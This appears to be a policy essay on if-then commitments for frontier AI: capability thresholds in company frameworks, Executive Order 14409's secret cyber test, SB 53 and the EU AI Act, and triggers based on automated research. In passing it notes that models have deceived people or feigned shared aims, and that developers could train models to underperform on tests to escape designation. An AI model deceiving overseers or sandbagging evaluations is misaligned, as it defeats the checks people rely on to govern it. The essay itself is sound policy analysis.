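Holden Karnofsky proposed if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign-policy think tank. A company or regulator promises that if an AI model has a given capability, specified protections must be in place. If they aren't ready, release or further development has to wait. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely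 to steal it. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions should neither release nor keep the model.

People can accept such a promise without agreeing on dates. Someone who expects the dangerous model next year will expect the protections next year too, while someone who thinks it will never exist gives up little beyond the cost of testing. A company can also use the promise to decide when to start preparing. If strong security takes two years to build, the company has to start two years before it expects to need it.

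Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist succeed, so evaluators give it easier tasks. A model that fails those is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with protections starting when tests show that the capability is near. The method suits dangers that a government can prevent, such as engineered pathogens, better than harm that builds up through many small incidents, such as gradual job losses.

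### Would an automatic response work?

Sarma and colleagues doubt that indicators should set off responses automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The researchers argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when a model reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would instead use indicators to structure a continuing assessment.

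The record of ignored milestones is weaker evidence against triggers than it seems, because nobody had attached a response to those milestones. No government had promised to act when a model passed the bar exam. If anything, the record suggests that milestones don't produce action by themselves, which is a reason to write the response down. The other reasons to doubt triggers are stronger. Even Anthropic, which had a written threshold for biological weapons, changed the wording as its models reached it.

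Some people who want a pause in AI development ask what commitments a careful person would have written in 2020, and argue that companies should now act as if they had made them. One likely commitment would have been to stop if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close to it.

This argument is a problem for anyone who relies on reassessment, because people who judge each new model only when it arrives can get used to behavior that would have alarmed them a few years earlier. But it also exposes a weakness in if-then commitments, since the pause it imagines would last until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed, and they might never agree. A careful person in 2020 might also have promised to stop AI development when a model passed the bar exam, a promise few people would defend today. Anyone who imagines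 2020 commitments now already knows which thresholds models have crossed.

### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has seven parts. The table shows how far Karnofsky's example fills them in.

| Part | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| What is measured | How much the model's advice would help a college-educated person with perhaps $50,000 and six months |
| Threshold | A substantial chance of producing and releasing the weapon, for instance above 10 percent |
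| Who measures | The developer, with outside auditors later |
| Who decides | Left open, though some company policies involve the board |
| Deadline | Before the developer releases or stores the model |
| Response | Reliable barriers to misuse and strong protection against theft |
| Condition for lifting | A pause ends when the protections are ready, but the example gives no end date for the protections |

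Although the example handles the response well, its main weakness is in who decides whether the threshold has been met. Measurements near the threshold will nearly always be ambiguous, so if the company that wants to sell the model also judges the result, it can find a reason to proceed without lying.

### What the companies promised

All the leading developers have agreed to the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each company is to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Anterola and colleagues summarize a 2025 comparison by METR of twelve published company policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and nine specified how often the company would run tests. All twelve included some mechanism for accountability, but only eight gave conditions for halting development. These counts show only whether a policy addresses a subject, so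 a vague condition counts as much as a precise one.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their cybersecurity thresholds very differently. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its "Critical" level covers a model that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind has one threshold, which depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale".

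Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's. OpenAI's level depends on what the model can do, while Google's depends on how much damage would follow. A model might reach only OpenAI's level if defenders had already repaired the flaws it could exploit. Google's criterion is closer to what governments care about, but it is harder to assess before release.

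Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold. Its earlier policy listed the danger but said the right threshold was unclear, and the February 2026 version dropped the category, although the company still runs cybersecurity tests. Two months later, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. A company can act responsibly without a trigger, but because Anthropic's policy didn't require the restriction, outsiders couldn't predict it or know when it should end.

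In February 2026 Anthropic also removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. In 2024 Karnofsky had described the company's policy as a promise to pause deployment and development whenever necessary to keep its other commitments. In its 2026 documents, Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem" and says the overall risk depends on several developers. Google DeepMind likewise says its framework protects society only if other companies provide similar protection.

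There is a serious argument against one company pausing alone. If the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for a year, the rival reaches the dangerous capability three months after the leader would have. The most advanced model then belongs to a company that didn't pause.

The argument against the change is that outsiders can't rely on a promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company weakens its conditions, or makes them harder to check, the others feel pressure to match it. Karnofsky had suggested a narrower escape clause, which would apply only if a developer that ignores the commitment is close to building a more capable model. The commitment would still bind a company with a large lead, which is when a pause would provide the most time.

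Karnofsky never expected companies to keep voluntary promises when doing so meant giving up large commercial opportunities. The plan was for companies to try out the promises and for governments to turn the practical ones into regulation, perhaps from about 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government acted in 2026, though not in the way Karnofsky described. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks later, on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects military networks,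 makes that determination after consulting other officials.

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and help choose those partners. The president had declined to sign an earlier draft with a 90-day review, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. The final order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

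Of the seven parts, the order names what to measure and who decides, but it keeps the threshold secret. It limits the government's early access to 30 days but sets no deadline for the NSA's determination. The largest gap is in the response to a model that crosses the threshold. The government may examine the model early and help choose who else sees it, but the order requires no protections. It also doesn't say when a model stops being covered, although an exceptional ability may become common within six months.

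The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could become a target for hackers.

Officials then restricted models by other means. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the controls forced both models out of public access. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June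 26 it limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

### Is it a license?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order's ban on licensing no longer means much, because a company that saw what happened to Anthropic would find it hard to refuse a request from the same government. The think tank accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a president deciding alone and in secret, because a president could favor a friendly company or give one political party early access to a new model.

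The description seems fair for GPT-5.6. The company had a product ready, the government asked it to wait, and the company released it broadly after officials agreed. The delay was only 12 days, but the company was still waiting for permission. However, one restricted company and one delayed launch don't show that every later model needed approval.

The legal basis is also weak. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the administration needed a statute, existing or new, to make licensing mandatory, and the order cites none. A Harvard Law Review essay calls export law a strained fit. Export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export, but a model's future answers don't exist yet, and a Commerce Department bureau has said that potential access is not a release. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category covering model weights, but the Trump administration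 rescinded it in May 2025.

Businesses can also object that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns. Companies can't plan for export controls that arrive without a published threshold the way they can for a known 30-day review. The administration's existing trigger provided for almost no response, so when it wanted to act, it used export controls that had no trigger.

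### A secret test and a secret rulebook

Agencies met the August 1 deadline, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On August 3, an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

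In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed it with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A startup could therefore be building a covered model without knowing how the review works. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

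There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape the designation. Publishing test material based on real weaknesses in government networks would also help attackers. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation sets under strict access controls, mainly because public benchmarks lose their value once developers optimize for them.

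None of this justifies hiding the procedure. The government could publish how long a review may last, what happens to a covered model and how a company can challenge the result without revealing any test questions. Secrecy about the procedure also weakens the trigger, because if the public and most of Congress don't know what should happen when a model crosses the threshold, they can't tell whether the government has done it.

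The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes an arrangement in which the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would take extra time, and the centers would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, since they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could still find errors that a single agency would miss.

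### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act impose legal duties and use training compute to decide which developers or models they cover, because a company knows that figure before anyone has tested the model. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk". For example, a small amount of additional training can change what a model does without exceeding the compute threshold. The article proposes combining any such screen with capability tests, incident reports and a power to update the criteria.

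| Part | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Training compute and company revenue | Training compute, though the European Commission can also consider other evidence |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" |
| Who measures | The developer | The developer, with checks by the Commission |
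| Who decides | The developer judges its own models, and the state attorney general can sue | The Commission |
| Deadline | A report by the time of release, and 15 days to report a serious incident or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two weeks to notify the Commission |
| Response | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
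| Condition for lifting | The company may revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | The developer can contest the label, and can request reassessment six months after a designation |

New York's law resembles California's but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anterola and colleagues explain that both laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition identifies the risks for companies to address, but not what a model must be able to do before a protection becomes compulsory.

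In California, each company sets the capability trigger in its own framework, so the law is only as strict as what the company promises. A developer that promises to pause can be penalized for breaking that promise, but it may also delete the promise if it explains why. The law therefore does more to stop companies from dropping their promises quietly than from dropping them openly, and it gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

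The European law goes further because it imposes duties that a company can't remove by rewriting its own policy, and the Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Its condition for lifting those duties is the clearest of any case here. But after a model crosses the compute threshold, developers and regulators must still make much of the judgment about which risks are acceptable. Crossing the threshold starts an inquiry into whether the model is dangerous, and a compute threshold can justify little more than that.

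### Has AI research already set off RAND's triggers?

Sarma and colleagues give two example triggers: AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would warrant reassessing plans that assume slow progress, but both examples leave out who measures, who decides, and by when.

The usual tests are too easy or too short for the project trigger. By May 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, METR's set of software tasks contained only a few that the best models couldn't finish. Two working weeks are 80 hours, but the longest of AISI's hacking tasks takes an expert 12. If 12 hours was the limit for the best models in April 2026 and that limit doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach 80 hours in about 13 months. The estimate is rough because hacking and software projects differ and recent models have beaten the trend, but 13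 months would leave little time to build and check tests of the right length.

The trigger also needs to state how often a model must succeed. Finishing one multiweek project in twenty shows that a model can do such work, but an employer might want it to finish nine in ten. If the trigger doesn't specify a rate, officials will cite whichever standard supports their existing view on whether to act.

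The research trigger is harder to measure because "more than half" could refer to tasks or to hours. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours a week on 16 small tasks and 36 hours on 4 large ones. An AI that takes over all the small tasks has automated 80 percent of the tasks but only 10 percent of the hours.

Hours are the better measure if the concern is speed. If AI does a share *a* of the work almost instantly, and the rest takes people as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

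1 / (1 − a).

Automating half of the work doubles its speed, and automating 80 percent increases it fivefold. AI progress would speed up by at most these amounts, because experiments also need computing power, and faster researchers may spend more time waiting for it.

The formula implies that the doubled rate of progress METR estimated at Anthropic would require at least half of the work to be automated, if nothing else changed. RAND's second trigger is therefore plausibly met or close to being met at one company, but only for work with clear goals. People still chose the research strategy and the new hypotheses when Sarma and colleagues wrote.

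METR's estimate is enough to justify a reassessment, which is all that RAND's triggers require, but it doesn't establish that more than half of all AI research is automated. Companies hold internal records that could show whether it is, but Sarma and colleagues expect competition and possible regulation to make them hesitant to share those records. A government that wants to use this trigger first needs a common definition and a reporting duty.

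### Five times the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the result of automation instead of its extent. Their trigger fires when AI speeds up progress to at least five times its earlier trend for at least three months.

The threshold comes from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's is a full generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, which it defines as two years' progress in one year, if automation is a plausible cause. The two are similar. Five times the normal rate for three months gives 15 months of progress, and twice the normal rate for a year gives 24, each 12 more than usual. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is compatible with either.

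To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For a new model, the rate of improvement is

r = (new score − earlier score) / (time between the models),

and the trigger fires if r is at least five times the baseline rate r₀, with at least three months between the two models.

This test has been applied to Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4, which comes from two Claude models released about a year apart. The 16-point gain fell short of the roughly 30 points needed to meet the threshold. The baseline rests on only two models, but it would have to be almost twice the true rate for that result to change.

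The trigger's baseline has to stay fixed. Suppose progress gets 50 percent faster every year. After four years it is five times as fast as at the start, but a rule that updated its baseline annually would only ever measure a 1.5-fold increase, and would never fire if its threshold were higher than that.

The most difficult part is determining what caused a speed-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a company's usual progress of 16 points a year comes from extra computing power and half from better research. If the contribution from computing power triples, progress doubles to 24 + 8 = 32 points a year without any automation by AI. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether the company's use of computing power also jumped, and whether scores on tests of AI research rose unusually fast. Both checks depend partly on data that companies don't publish.

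One argument is that rapid progress may deserve extra safety measures whatever caused it, because defenses against hacking or biological misuse have less time to adapt. This is convincing for those defenses, but not for a rule that slows automated research, because that rule would do little if the progress came from a larger data center. A trigger can leave out the cause only if its response would help in either case.

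Even with perfect attribution, the trigger would fire late. Its score reflects progress made before the new model could help with research, and the company may have used the model internally for months before releasing it. A company could also postpone a release to stay below the threshold. If progress continued at five times the trend after the trigger fired, a measure with a lead time of 14 months would take effect after almost six years of ordinary progress. The rule might work as a last resort that every company accepts, but a government would need to begin preparing when progress reached something closer to twice the trend.

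### What happens if nobody decides

RAND's objection applies most strongly to triggers that impose an expensive response with no room for judgment. Karnofsky worries about judgment that never leads to action. A trigger can address both concerns if it automatically starts a temporary measure and requires a named official to decide what comes next.

A hypothetical cybersecurity rule could require a developer to restrict a model to vetted customers for 90 days if two separate teams of evaluators find that the model takes control of a defended test network in at least half of its attempts. Within the first 30 days, the responsible official would publish a decision, with reasons, to end the restriction, change it or extend it once. Everything except the test network would be public.

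The rule also has to set what happens when an official misses the deadline. For hacking, the limit could lapse after 90 days, because defenders gain most from a head start and a slow agency shouldn't be able to keep a useful product off the market indefinitely. For a model that could help people make a pandemic pathogen, protections should stay until someone decides to lift them, since nobody can undo the harm. In both cases the default matters more than the exact threshold, because a busy government will often let the default take effect.

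US agencies would probably need new legislation to impose such a rule. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider letting the government restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would give the government more formal power over AI than Executive Order 14409 does. It would also give companies a published procedure and a court to appeal to, which would have helped Anthropic's customers in June.
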